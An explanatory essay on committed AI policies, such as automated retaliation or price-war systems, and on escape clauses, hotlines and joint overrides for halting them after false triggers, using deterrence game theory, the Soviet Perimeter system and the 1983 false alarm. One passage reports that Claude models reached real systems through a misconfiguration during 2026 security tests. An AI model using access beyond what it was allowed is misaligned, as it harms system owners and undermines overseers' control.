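# Escape clauses, hotlines and joint overrides for committed AI policies

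## Why a committed AI policy might need a way back

A committed AI policy is a rule that an AI system will carry out once its trigger fires, even if the system's owner no longer wants it to. A government might set a military system to strike back automatically after an attack, or a company might set a pricing system to start a price war whenever a rival enters its market. This commitment makes the threat believable, but it is also dangerous because the system will go ahead even when the trigger fires by mistake.

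Strategists worked on this problem for nuclear weapons long before anyone could hand such a decision to software, and much of the evidence still comes from the nuclear case. Three arrangements might let an owner call off a policy after an error. An escape clause is a condition, written into the commitment from the start, under which the owner may set it aside. A hotline is a standing line for urgent messages between rivals. A joint override is a power to stop the policy that works only if several holders agree. All three have the same difficulty, which is that the threat deters because nobody can withdraw it, so adding a way to withdraw it may make the threat empty again.

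### The threat as a two-step game

The defender is the side whose system holds the policy, and the challenger is the side the threat is meant to deter. The challenger moves first and either attacks or holds back. An attack is worth 30 to it. The defender then chooses whether to punish, which lowers the challenger's payoff by 100 and the defender's by 40. The units are arbitrary, and only the comparisons matter. In a harder variant, the attack is worth 80, so the punishment exceeds the challenger's gain by only 20 instead of 70.

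| What happens | Challenger | Challenger, harder variant | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no punishment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no punishment | 30 | 80 | damage from the attack |
| Attack, then punishment | −70 | −20 | damage from the attack, plus 40 |
| Punishment by mistake, no attack | −100 | −100 | −40 |

We can solve such a game by reasoning backwards from the last move. Suppose the attack has already happened. Punishing the challenger would not undo the damage, and the defender would lose another 40 by doing it. A defender who decides afresh at that point will therefore not punish. The challenger can work this out in advance, so it expects to gain 30 rather than lose 70, and it attacks. The defender's warning was a bluff, a threat it would not carry out when the time came. A heavier punishment would not help, because even if the challenger stood to lose 1,000, the defender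 would still refuse to lose 40 to inflict it.

The threat does pass a weaker test, Nash equilibrium, which requires only that neither side could gain by changing its own plan alone. "Punish any attack" paired with "never attack" qualifies because the challenger would drop from 0 to −70 by attacking, and the defender never has to carry out its threat. Subgame perfection is stricter and requires a plan to be the best course from every point that play could reach, including the points the plan is meant to prevent. A research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation on conflict between advanced AI systems uses a similar game to show that one-off threats fail this requirement.

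They also note that real people are less predictable than in the theory. Someone who will face the same opponent again may punish now in order to be believed later. In experiments where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing, people regularly reject unfair offers at their own expense, which is much like carrying out a threat when doing so no longer benefits them. So a human defender may well punish an attack, but a challenger can't be sure of this beforehand and may attack if they doubt it.

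### Giving up the choice

Commitment, as the economist Thomas Schelling described it in the 1960s, changes the last move. The defender either removes the option of not punishing or makes that option worse for itself than punishing. If the defender would forfeit 50 by letting an attack pass, it does better to punish and lose 40. The challenger then expects −70 from attacking and 0 from not attacking, so it doesn't attack. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two cars drive at each other and the first driver to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other knows that driver can no longer swerve and has to swerve to avoid a crash.

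Nuclear powers have looked for ways to make their threats binding. In *Out of the Loop*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) review several, including public threats that a leader would be embarrassed to drop, launch authority for junior officers and forces on hair-trigger alert. All of these still require a person to decide to fire. An automated launch system leaves less of that decision to people, though they still design it, switch it on and may be able to override it. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation should therefore make a threat more believable, and their surveys in Britain found some support for this, though it was uneven.

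Software offers a defender more than one way to do this. The simplest is automatic execution, because a program has no stake in the 40 unless its designers give it one. Another is code that the rival can read. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can inspect the other player's program. His example was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither does. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting anything else. Similarly, a challenger who could read the line "if attacked, punish" would not have to guess at the defender's resolve, but would still need to know that the program controls the weapon. Researchers at the Effective Altruism Foundation illustrate this problem with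 two robots that must each press a button. A robot's code may give one answer while its hand does something else.

An owner can commit to a policy by delegating the decision to an agent with different goals. Economists have long studied managers whose job is to keep a firm in its market regardless of profit. Such a manager will fight a new competitor even at losses the owner would not accept. An AI system could fill the same role, carrying out the policy even after its owner became reluctant.

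In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Anni Leskelä at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict among advanced AI systems, sorted the possible mechanisms for credible commitment between AI systems and found serious problems with every one. Reading each other's code suits systems with a compact, orderly design, but current training methods tend to produce large, opaque ones. A system that rebuilt itself to be legible might first have changed something in its surroundings, where an inspector would not look. Delegating the commitment leaves the same problem, because the delegate may be as hard to read as its owner and the delegation must also be believable.

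A much more powerful outside system could arbitrate by checking whether a promise is sincere, but running it might take more resources than the promises are worth. It might also fail to understand the weaker system, just as human scientists still cannot fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. Systems could also vouch for one another through chains of trust, where A trusts B and B trusts C, if the right links exist. Reputation fails when it matters most, because a player that expects to eliminate its rivals has no future dealings to protect. It may have behaved honestly until then only because the stakes were low.

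That leaves simple automatic devices. An outsider can easily understand them, but they cannot adapt to unforeseen events, and a clever owner may still arrange a way round them. Leskelä observes that most ways of proving a commitment need some effort from the other side, and the target of a threat has little reason to help. A kidnapper, for example, cannot hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostage. A simple automatic device needs no such help. This conclusion is tentative, but if it is right, threats will tend to rely on the mechanism that leaves the least room to reconsider and handles mistakes worst.

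### Perimeter and the false alarm of 1983

The nearest thing to a real case is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which Soviet engineers devised in the 1970s. They feared a surprise strike that would kill the leadership before it could order a reply. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair reconstructed how it worked in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, would send part of the missiles' unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow, which could then act alone. The station's instruments monitored for nearby nuclear explosions and any break in communications with the General Staff. If it detected these signs, the station would form a launch order and send it through a buried antenna to communications rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would then fly over the missile fields for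 half an hour, broadcasting the order to fire. In a test on 13 November 1984, one of these rockets launched a long-range missile this way.

Accounts differ on how much the system left for a person to do. Blair described a small team carrying out "certain mechanical procedures", with everything else automatic. In Schwartz and Horowitz's version, the system checked radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors and looked for a live link to the leadership. If it found none, it passed launch authority to a low-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Soviet insiders contradict each other more sharply in the interviews that Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) collected for the US Defense Department in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in 1992 that the system was in place and that nobody needed to push a button.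 Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his staff had designed it, said a year later that the automatic trigger "was never realized". According to Surikov, the head of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

The 1984 test showed that the rockets could relay an order, but it did not show that sensors alone could start one. The account with an officer in the bunker seems more likely, since Blair also gave it in 2003, but it remains uncertain.

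On any of these accounts Perimeter differed from the doomsday machine of fiction. Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) recounts that the strategist Herman Kahn imagined that device in 1960 as a computer with enough bombs to destroy the earth, which would go off by itself after an attack and which nobody could stop. Stanley Kubrick used a version of it in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Perimeter, by contrast, stayed off in peacetime. When Hines and colleagues asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was not on and that commanders would activate it only in a crisis. The film's machine would also have fired if the leaders had survived and changed their minds, as a writer in Slate pointed out in 2007, whereas Perimeter took over only when they had fallen silent. Perimeter therefore preserved retaliation if its owners died, but it did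 not bind living owners who were reluctant to retaliate, as the defender in the two-step game needs.

The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter anyone. We can therefore learn about accidents and safeguards from its history, but very little about whether automation deters an opponent. RAND, the American research organisation, lists a false attack warning from Perimeter as one of three routes to an unintended nuclear war. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know, but clearly higher in a crisis. The system would be on in a crisis, so the peacetime switch would give no protection then.

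A year before the Perimeter test, a false alarm showed how a trigger can go wrong. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. The satellite system indicated one American missile launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol, in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), think the cause was sunlight on high clouds above an American missile base in Montana. Soviet engineers had chosen a shallow viewing angle, across the edge of the earth, to keep natural light out of the sensors. Close to the equinox, that angle put the sun, the clouds and the satellite in line, and the clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite.

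The officer in command, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. The alarm probably went up the chain automatically and Petrov called his superiors to insist that it was false, though some accounts, including Schwartz and Horowitz's, say he kept the warning to himself. Several command posts stood between his bunker and any decision to launch, so the popular story that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is also exaggerated. Korobushin said that the Soviet side did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. Perimeter would not have fired either, even if it had been in service and switched on, because no bomb had exploded and the General Staff could still be reached.

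A policy that acted directly on the satellite warnings would have punished an opponent that had done nothing. The engineers seem to have added a satellite with a different view of the missile fields the following year, once they knew what to guard against. On the night of the false alarm, Petrov doubted the warning because of his idea of how wars begin, which nobody had written into the software.

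### What a way back has to supply

In the two-step game, a false trigger occurs when the policy fires although the challenger did not attack. The challenger loses 100, the defender loses 40, and nobody benefits. The error rate also affects how well the threat deters. Better sensors make false triggers rarer, but no sensor is perfect, so the defender will want a revocation channel, which is any arrangement that can stop a committed policy after its trigger has fired. Revocation is rightful after a false trigger and wrongful after a real attack.

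Escape clauses, hotlines and joint overrides each give a defender a different part of what it needs to stop a committed AI policy. An escape clause provides a rule for stopping, such as "stand down if radar finds no missiles within ten minutes", but someone still has to check the radar, and the system has to follow the rule. A hotline provides information about whether to stop. A challenger could use it to explain that its missiles are still in their silos, but a challenger that really had attacked could say the same, and the hotline can't stop the system. A joint override provides the authority to stop, for example by letting any three of five keyholders halt the system together, though the keyholders may have no agreed standard and no reliable facts. Petrov had some information and good judgement that night, but people several levels above him had the authority.

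Adding a revocation channel gives the game a third move, in which the defender may halt the system after the trigger has fired. Backward reasoning now starts from that move. Halting saves the defender 40 after either a false trigger or a real attack, and the challenger would welcome it in both cases because it escapes a loss of 100. A defender who is free to choose will therefore halt the system every time. The challenger will foresee this, so the attack is worth 30 to it again. Without the third move, the threat remains credible, but the defender cannot halt the system after a false trigger.

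## How much deterrence survives when a threat can be revoked

Most revocation channels would restrict when a defender can halt its system. A keyholder may have to agree, or the stop order may have to come with the right evidence. Such a channel could prevent punishment after most false triggers and still let it go ahead after nearly every real attack. How much deterrence survives depends on how well the channel separates false triggers from real attacks.

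### The deterrence condition

The calculation needs six quantities. The values for d and f are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g | the challenger's gain from an attack | 30, or 80 in the harder variant |
| L | the challenger's loss from punishment | 100 |
| d | chance that a real attack fires the trigger | 0.95 |
| f | chance that the trigger fires without an attack | 0.05 |
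| a | wrongful revocation rate: how often the defender halts the system after a real attack has fired it | varies |
| r | rightful revocation rate: how often the defender halts the system after a false trigger | varies |

Suppose the challenger attacks. It gains g whatever happens next. The trigger fires with chance d and the punishment goes ahead unless the defender wrongly revokes it, so the challenger suffers punishment with chance d(1 − a). On average it can expect g − L × d(1 − a). If it holds back, it gains nothing and may still suffer from a false trigger that nobody revokes, so it can expect −L × f(1 − r). The threat deters the challenger if attacking pays no better than holding back:

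g ≤ L × [d(1 − a) − f(1 − r)]

The right-hand side, which we can call the deterrence limit, is the value of the most tempting attack that the threat can still deter. The bracket is how much attacking raises the challenger's risk of punishment.

Some well-known treatments of deterrence count only the punishment that follows an attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) worked out the smallest chance of punishment that will deter a rival. With the numbers used here, it is 0.3 for an attack worth 30 and 0.8 for one worth 80. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, reaches the same threshold for a coalition of states that votes on whether to retaliate. Schelling also compares accidents to a watchdog that bites people who aren't trespassing, and Aambø calculates how often the coalition would retaliate against a state that had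 done nothing. But the risk of an accident doesn't affect the rival's decision in either model. Including it raises both thresholds by f(1 − r), to 0.35 and 0.85 when there is no channel.

### Why punishing the innocent weakens a threat

A threat gives the challenger a reason to hold back only if holding back is safer than attacking. Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank, quotes Schelling's point that "One more step and I'll shoot" deters only if it comes with the assurance "And if you stop I won't". Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that coercion often fails because its targets expect punishment even if they comply, and that a more credible threat makes the assurance less credible. A committed AI policy is an extreme case of this trade-off.

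Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, applied similar reasoning to nuclear war in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He defined the Soviet "critical risk" as the probability of an American first strike at which Soviet leaders would do equally well by striking or waiting. Above that probability, deterrence fails, even if peace would be far better for them than a war they had started. His example was a plan to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. A surprise attack could easily destroy the missiles, so they would add little to American retaliation, but they would make an American first strike more damaging, giving Soviet leaders more reason to strike early. In the running example, the comparable figure is the chance of mistaken punishment above which attacking becomes the better choice. With no wrongful revocations, it is 0.65 for an attack worth 30 and 0.15 for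 one worth 80.

Economists who study courts use almost the same formula. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, sets out the usual argument, in which the penalty that deters an offender is the full sanction multiplied by one minus the sum of the rates of wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal. An extra percentage point of either error therefore weakens deterrence by the same amount. Nicita and Rizzolli (2014), in *In dubio pro reo*, credit Ivan Png with first showing, in 1986, that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors*, point out that the two errors matter equally only if people are risk-neutral. The deterrence condition also assumes that the challenger is risk-neutral.

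Lando also found an exception for mistakes about who committed a crime. A court may convict someone of another person's robbery whether or not they rob a bank themselves, so that risk doesn't affect the decision to rob one. For a committed policy, f should likewise include only the false triggers that the challenger would escape by attacking. If the system can punish only once, as in an all-out nuclear reply, a challenger that attacks escapes any later false trigger, so all of them count. A pricing system can start one price war after another, so a rival that enters the market today still faces next year's mistakes, and f should exclude them.

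### When a channel makes the threat stronger

With no channel, a and r are both zero and the deterrence limit is 100 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 90. If the defender adds a channel that halts 90 percent of false triggers and, by mistake, 2 percent of the punishments that follow real attacks, the limit rises to 100 × (0.931 − 0.005) = 92.6. The channel reduces the expected punishment for holding back by 4.5 and for attacking by only 1.9, so the threat deters slightly more than it did when nobody could revoke it.

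A less accurate channel soon reverses this. The table keeps r at 0.9 and changes only the wrongful revocation rate.

| Wrongful revocation rate (a) | Deterrence limit | Deters an attack worth 30? | Deters an attack worth 80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 90 | yes | yes |
| 0.02 | 92.6 | yes | yes |
| 0.15 | 80.3 | yes | yes |
| 0.30 | 66 | yes | no |
| 0.50 | 47 | yes | no |
| 0.70 | 28 | no | no |
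| 1 | −0.5 | no | no |

In the last row, the limit falls below zero because an attacker is certain to escape punishment, while a challenger that holds back still faces a small risk of it. A heavier punishment would not help here either, because L only multiplies the bracket.

Comparing the limit with and without a channel shows that a channel raises deterrence only if f × r is greater than d × a, which means that it must prevent more punishments of the innocent than of the guilty. In the example, a must stay below 0.047, or about one real attack in 21. Better sensors make this condition much stricter. If the chance of a false trigger is 0.001 instead of 0.05, a must stay below roughly one in a thousand, a standard that few procedures run by people under pressure could reliably meet. A defender with good sensors should therefore expect to lose some deterrence with almost any channel. The possible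 gain is also small. In the original example, a perfect channel adds only 5 to the limit, while a very bad one can remove all 90.

### How much deterrence a defender can spare

Most defenders don't need all the deterrence they have. If the attack is worth 30 and the limit is 90, the defender can lose a good deal before the challenger changes its mind. Rearranging the condition gives the highest wrongful revocation rate that the threat can survive:

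a ≤ 1 − [g/L + f(1 − r)] / d

With r at 0.9, the threat still deters an attack worth 30 until a reaches about 0.68, so the channel could wrongly stop about two out of three punishments. The threat deters an attack worth 80 only until a reaches about 0.15.

In return, the defender punishes by mistake less often. It loses 40 from each mistaken punishment, so while the challenger holds back, its expected loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2 without the channel and only 0.2 with it. The challenger's expected loss from accidents falls from 5 to 0.5. Both sides are better off as long as the threat still deters. Schelling gave similar advice about threats in general, saying that a threatener who might carry one out by accident should choose the smallest chance of punishment that still deters.

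But the defender rarely knows g exactly. Suppose it sees a 98 percent chance that the attack is worth less than 66 to the challenger and a 2 percent chance that it is worth between 66 and 90. A channel with a = 0.3 would then add a 2 percent chance of an attack that the irrevocable threat would have prevented. If we include the defender's losses from punishing that attack, the channel is still worth having when the damage from the attack is below about 64. A price war might do that little harm relative to the losses from punishing it, but a nuclear attack would do far more. For the channel to be worth having in the nuclear case, the defender would need a much lower a or much better knowledge of its opponent.

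### How the bluff returns

In practice both sides can change a, which we have so far treated as fixed, like the failure rate of a sensor. A defender who can still choose after the trigger has fired will halt the system every time, so a and r both become 1 and the deterrence limit is zero.

Schelling warned that to say one "may" carry out a threat is to admit that one has kept the power to decide. He thought such a threat could still work if the final decision was partly outside the threatener's control, and gave the example of a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war. The same distinction applies to revocation. Suppose a fixed procedure that the defender cannot alter stops 30 percent of punishments after real attacks. The threat then deters any attack worth up to 66 to the attacker. If the defender merely predicts that it will give way 30 percent of the time, the threat deters nothing, because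 the defender will have the same reason to give way every time. A revocable threat therefore deters only if the revocation rate is fixed before the trigger fires, and even then it deters less than an irrevocable one.

Even a defender with something to lose may back down more often than it expects. The defender that would lose 50 by letting a real attack pass would lose 40 by punishing, whether or not the attack was real. It should therefore punish only when it is at least 80 percent sure that the attack was real. If it thought beforehand that an attack had a 1 percent chance, an alarm from the system in the example would be genuine only about 16 percent of the time. To be 80 percent sure after the alarm, it would have needed to put the chance of an attack at 17 percent before it. An effective threat makes attacks rare, which makes any alarm look like a mistake. The problem is worst for systems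 that act on a warning, before there is any damage to see.

The challenger can also raise a by making an attack look like an accident. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that disrupted centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by their own people. Suppose such a disguise reduces the value of an attack from 80 to 70 but raises a from 0.02 to 0.5. The deterrence limit then drops from 92.6 to 47, so the attack becomes worthwhile. The defender therefore has to judge a channel by the best-disguised attack the challenger could make, and how well an attack can be disguised depends on how the defender checks for errors.

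A challenger may also be unsure whether the defender can change its mind. If it thinks there is a 14 percent chance that the defender would always halt, that is enough to justify trying an attack worth 80 against the channel with a = 0.02. The attack would usually trigger punishment, and both sides would suffer. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, find the same danger in a model where a defender is penalized for abandoning its threats. When the penalty is too small, defenders who don't intend to fight make the same threats as those who do. Challengers sometimes test these threats and end up at war with a defender who did intend to fight.

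Sawada and colleagues suggest committing to something less dangerous than retaliation. A government could adopt a rule, perhaps run by an algorithm, before it knows how much a future dispute will matter to it. The rule would turn the government's willingness to fight into visible and costly actions, but the government would still decide whether to fight. A mistake in applying the rule might waste equipment or cause alarm, but it wouldn't directly punish anyone.

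### Which alarms a committed defender should answer

In a 2020 model designed for cyberattacks, where the victim may not know who attacked or whether anyone did, Baliga and colleagues examine what happens when evidence varies in strength. One of several potential attackers may get an opportunity to strike. The defender then receives a signal, which can range from nothing unusual to strong evidence against one of them, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It may react to a false alarm, miss a real attack or blame the wrong attacker. Retaliating against the guilty party benefits the defender, but retaliating against an innocent one does it more harm than good. Unlike the defender in the running example, it would willingly punish an attacker it was sure of, so only doubt about the facts would stop it.

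An attacker in this model strikes if its gain is larger than the increase in the risk of retaliation that striking causes. This is the earlier deterrence condition, summed over many kinds of signal. Fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence, because each remaining alarm is more convincing and striking therefore adds more to the risk of retaliation. A channel that halted only false triggers would also make striking add more to that risk.

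Better detection can increase attacks if the defender has made no commitment. In one of their examples, the attacker gains a third as much from an attack as it loses from retaliation. An alarm goes off in three-quarters of attacks, but also a quarter of the time when nobody attacks. The attacker strikes a quarter of the time, and the defender retaliates after two-thirds of alarms. Then the defender learns to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses. It finds the code in a quarter of attacks and always retaliates when it does. An alarm without the code is now weaker evidence of an attack, because a real attack might have contained it, so the defender retaliates after only a third of those alarms. The attacker then strikes a third of the time instead of a quarter.

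A revocation channel that checks for proof of an attack could cause the same problem. A defender that has come to expect proof will be more willing to halt when it finds none, so a will rise for every attack that leaves no proof.

In a second example, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers and Iran is the defender. Iran starts to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of them look Saudi. Iran can no longer trust the evidence against Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating for attacks that look Saudi, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look Israeli, which makes the evidence against Israel unreliable too. In the end Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack whenever they can.

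Baliga and colleagues prove that no attacker strikes more often when the defender can commit in advance to a retaliation policy. The defender should commit to retaliating more after at least some signals, but it may do better to retaliate less after others. They illustrate this with a clear signal, which follows half of all attacks and a sixth of quiet periods, and a vague one, which is equally likely whether or not anyone has attacked. Without commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either signal, and the attacker strikes at every opportunity. With commitment, the defender retaliates three-quarters of the time after the clear signal and never after the vague one, and the attacker strikes at only half its opportunities. Retaliating after the vague signal did not deter attacks, because it raised the attacker's risk of punishment equally whether or not it struck.

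*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019), a shorter policy piece, recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it isn't. For a committed AI policy, this would mean disallowing revocation after clear evidence of an attack and allowing it after ambiguous evidence. But a challenger who can choose will prefer an ambiguous attack. When the 2020 model lets one attacker pose as another, the attacker most often imitates rivals that are aggressive and easy to identify, because the defender readily believes they are guilty. By the same reasoning, a challenger facing a revocable threat would imitate whatever kind of accident the defender is used to seeing.

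They also find that a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because an unsure defender is tempted to use it instead of a stronger one. A channel that let the owner reduce the punishment after the trigger fired would create a similar temptation.

### What a single round leaves out

The deterrence condition covers one decision and one possible punishment. False triggers matter much more over a longer period, since a 5 percent chance of one each year becomes about 40 percent over ten years. If the challenger compares attacking now with waiting ten more years, and an attack would settle the matter either way, the deterrence limit without a channel falls from 90 to about 55, so an attack worth 80 becomes attractive. With a channel where r = 0.9 and a = 0.02, the limit is still about 88. The break-even rule also becomes much looser, because a can now reach about 0.37 before the channel reduces deterrence.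 A channel may therefore be essential to a threat that has to stand for years, even if it would add little to one meant for a single crisis.

Both this calculation and the model by Baliga and colleagues also keep the roles of attacker and defender separate. In reality, an innocent challenger that is punished may strike back, so the defender could lose much more than 40 from a mistake. This possibility makes preventing accidents more valuable than it is in the example.

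Reputation also cannot form in a single round. Suppose a challenger thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the defender always halts its system, and a 90 percent chance that the channel works with r = 0.9 and a = 0.02. If the challenger sees the defender halt after a false trigger, the 10 percent estimate rises only to 11 percent, because a committed system would usually have halted too. If it sees the defender halt after a real attack, the estimate rises to about 85 percent and the deterrence limit falls to about 14. The defender therefore loses very little credibility from a rightful revocation, provided that everyone watching can tell the trigger was false.

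## Revoking a threat once an error has been verified

An escape clause can show observers that a trigger was false, because it makes revocation depend on a check. Someone must claim that an error occurred and provide evidence, and the system stands down only if the evidence meets a standard the defender set before the trigger fired.

### From the trigger to the ruling

Suppose a company's pricing system is set to start a price war whenever a rival enters its market, and it is triggered when it finds a rival's product on sale in the company's home region. Instead of cutting prices at once, a system with an escape clause begins a holding period of, say, ten days, during which it prepares the price cuts but does not make them. It also saves its records so that nobody can alter them later.

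During those ten days, the rival or the company's own staff may claim an error. The claimant must say what kind of error occurred, because each kind needs different evidence. For example, a wholesaler may have resold old stock without the rival's knowledge, which invoices would show. A judge, who may be a person, a panel or a program, then decides whether the evidence meets the standard. If it does, the system cancels the price war and goes back to watching the market. If nobody makes a claim, or the judge rejects it, the price cuts go ahead on the tenth day.

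Only a ruling that an error has occurred can be allowed to stop the system. The threat would not be credible if its maker could simply switch the system off, and a rival's unsupported denial does not prove that there was an error.

### Four ways a trigger can be wrong

In the simplest case, the reported attack never happened, as in the false alarm of 1983. A defender can often discover such an error alone, by checking a second sensor that works on a different principle or by waiting to see whether any missiles land.

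An accident is harder to recognise because the damage is real and the challenger's own system caused it. The AI company Anthropic found four such incidents in 2026, in which its Claude models got into real systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without access to the internet, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to it. The owners of those systems could have seen the intrusion, but they would have needed the other side's instructions and settings to tell that nobody had ordered it.

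Sometimes the attack was real and deliberate, but someone other than the challenger carried it out. An innocent challenger can open its records to inspection, but finding no trace of the attack proves little because the records may be incomplete. The best evidence points to the real attacker, but the challenger may have no way to find it.

The last possibility is that the policy's own code or trigger was wrong. The rule may misfire even if the sensors are accurate, for example if a pricing system counts a rival's change of brand name as a new entry. To show this, someone has to compare the code with a statement of the policy's purpose. The defender should write that statement, with examples, before switching the system on. Otherwise a defender with second thoughts can decide that the rule was never meant to cover the attack that has just happened.

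| What went wrong | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it | How someone could abuse the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happened | Independent sensors, no damage by the expected time | Defender | The challenger hides or delays the damage |
| It happened by accident | Instructions, settings and logs from before the event, replays | Challenger | The challenger stages an accident |
| Someone else did it | A trail to another party | Third parties, or nobody | The challenger plants a false trail |
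| The code or trigger was wrong | The policy's written purpose, its code, test cases | Defender | The defender reinterprets the rule |

If accidents count as false triggers, a challenger that can expect the threat to be revoked after every genuine accident has less reason to prevent them. The defender may prefer to excuse only accidents that happened despite reasonable care, but then the judge must also decide whether the challenger took reasonable care, which is a vaguer question than whether the event was an accident.

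### When checking is worth the cost

Economists call the general problem costly state verification, after Robert Townsend's 1979 work. One party knows a fact that matters to both, and the other must pay to verify it. For example, an investor cannot see a borrower's profits without an audit. Auditing every year would be wasteful, so the investor audits only when the borrower reports that it cannot pay in full.

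*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) adds such a check to a delegation problem. A head office leaves a spending decision to a division manager, who knows what the division needs but always wants somewhat more than the head office would approve. The head office cannot correct this bias with bonuses or fines. Its only tools are restricting the manager's choice of budgets and paying for an audit that reveals the division's true need.

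Without audits, the best rule under fairly general conditions is a cap, below which managers spend as they like. With audits, the head office can add an escape clause. Suppose the cap is 10 million. A manager who needs 8 million spends a little more. One who needs 10.5 million stays at 10, because the gap is too small to justify an audit. One who needs 15 million asks for an audit, proves the need and receives exactly 15. The head office punishes any manager who asks for an audit but needs too little to qualify.

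Halac and Yared prove that this is the best rule if an audit is cheap enough and worth using at all. Auditing lets the head office give the neediest divisions the right budget and stops the others from posing as needy to get more money. Even if audits are very cheap, the head office should not audit everyone, because the managers with the least need will accept a small budget offered without an audit.

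When audits are more expensive, the head office may do better to audit only the claims in the middle. This still stops managers with modest needs from inflating them, and it saves the cost of auditing the largest claims. But because the largest claims go through without proof, managers in the middle are tempted to exaggerate. To keep them honest, the head office has to make the budgets for the largest claims so large that managers in the middle would not want them, and it may also have to give audited managers more than the audit shows they need. If the head office can revise budgets after an audit, it will not hand over this extra money, so the cap with an escape clause is again the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile.

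They also solve a simpler case in which the manager wants as much money as possible, regardless of need. The escape clause is then best whenever auditing is worth its cost. Every unaudited manager gets the same budget, because a manager with this bias would never use discretion well.

A clause also has to define what counts as an emergency. Halac and Yared give the example of Germany, where until 2010 the government could set aside its budget rule in case of a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The current clause covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament must approve both its use and a plan to pay down the extra debt. Narrower wording leaves less to argue about but may miss a case that nobody foresaw. Tangerås and Gick (2021), in *Contracting with Endogenously Incomplete Commitment*, find that escape clauses are valuable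 when too few contracts are on offer to fit every type of person who might sign one. Similarly, a policy that covered every situation correctly would not need an escape clause.

### A defender who would rather be lenient

We can apply this model to a committed policy by treating the defender who writes the policy as the head office and the same defender, once the trigger has fired, as the manager. Halac and Yared's model covers a similar case, in which a person sets savings rules for a later self who will be tempted to spend. Here, the later self is tempted to be lenient and wants to halt the system whatever the facts are, so its bias is of the extreme kind. The matching rule gives it no discretion and requires punishment unless somebody proves an error. If the punishment could vary in size and the bias were milder, the defender might be allowed to make small reductions at will and larger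 ones only after a check.

In the running example, a check that clears an innocent challenger 90 percent of the time saves the defender an average of 36 after a false trigger. If the challenger never attacks, the defender should be willing to pay up to 36 for each check. The challenger has even more reason to pay, because the check saves it 90.

The comparison with a head office auditing a division fails once the audit is over. A head office that has learned what the division needs is willing to provide it, so it needs little resolve to follow its own rule. A defender that has confirmed a real attack still does not want to punish it, so checking cannot replace commitment. The system must act on the result of the check as strictly as it would have acted on the original trigger.

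In the model, the threat of punishment also discourages false claims, but a challenger that really attacked faces punishment anyway, so it may as well claim an error. Unless a failed claim carries an extra penalty, the defender should expect to have to check a claim after almost every trigger.

Another problem is that neither side gains by exposing a false claim of error. A company's head office wants to catch managers who exaggerate, but once the trigger has fired, both the challenger and the defender want the system to halt. Courts rely on an opposing lawyer to attack weak evidence, and an escape clause would need someone in a similar role, with a duty to argue that the attack was real and nothing to gain from a halt.

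### How far evidence should move the judge

Suppose that after an accident an innocent challenger can produce a certain log 90 percent of the time, and that after an attack a guilty one can forge it 10 percent of the time. The log is then nine times as likely to appear after an accident as after an attack, so it multiplies the odds of an accident by nine:

odds of an accident after the log = odds before × (0.9 / 0.1)

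If an accident and an attack seemed equally likely, the log raises the odds of an accident from even to nine to one, or a 90 percent chance. If an attack seemed 90 percent likely, the odds of an accident start at one to nine, and the same log only makes them even. A missing log divides the odds by nine. The last row below applies this arithmetic to the earlier example of an alarm in quiet times, which had an 84 percent chance of being false before any check.

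| Chance of an error before the check | If the log appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 84% | 98% | 37% |

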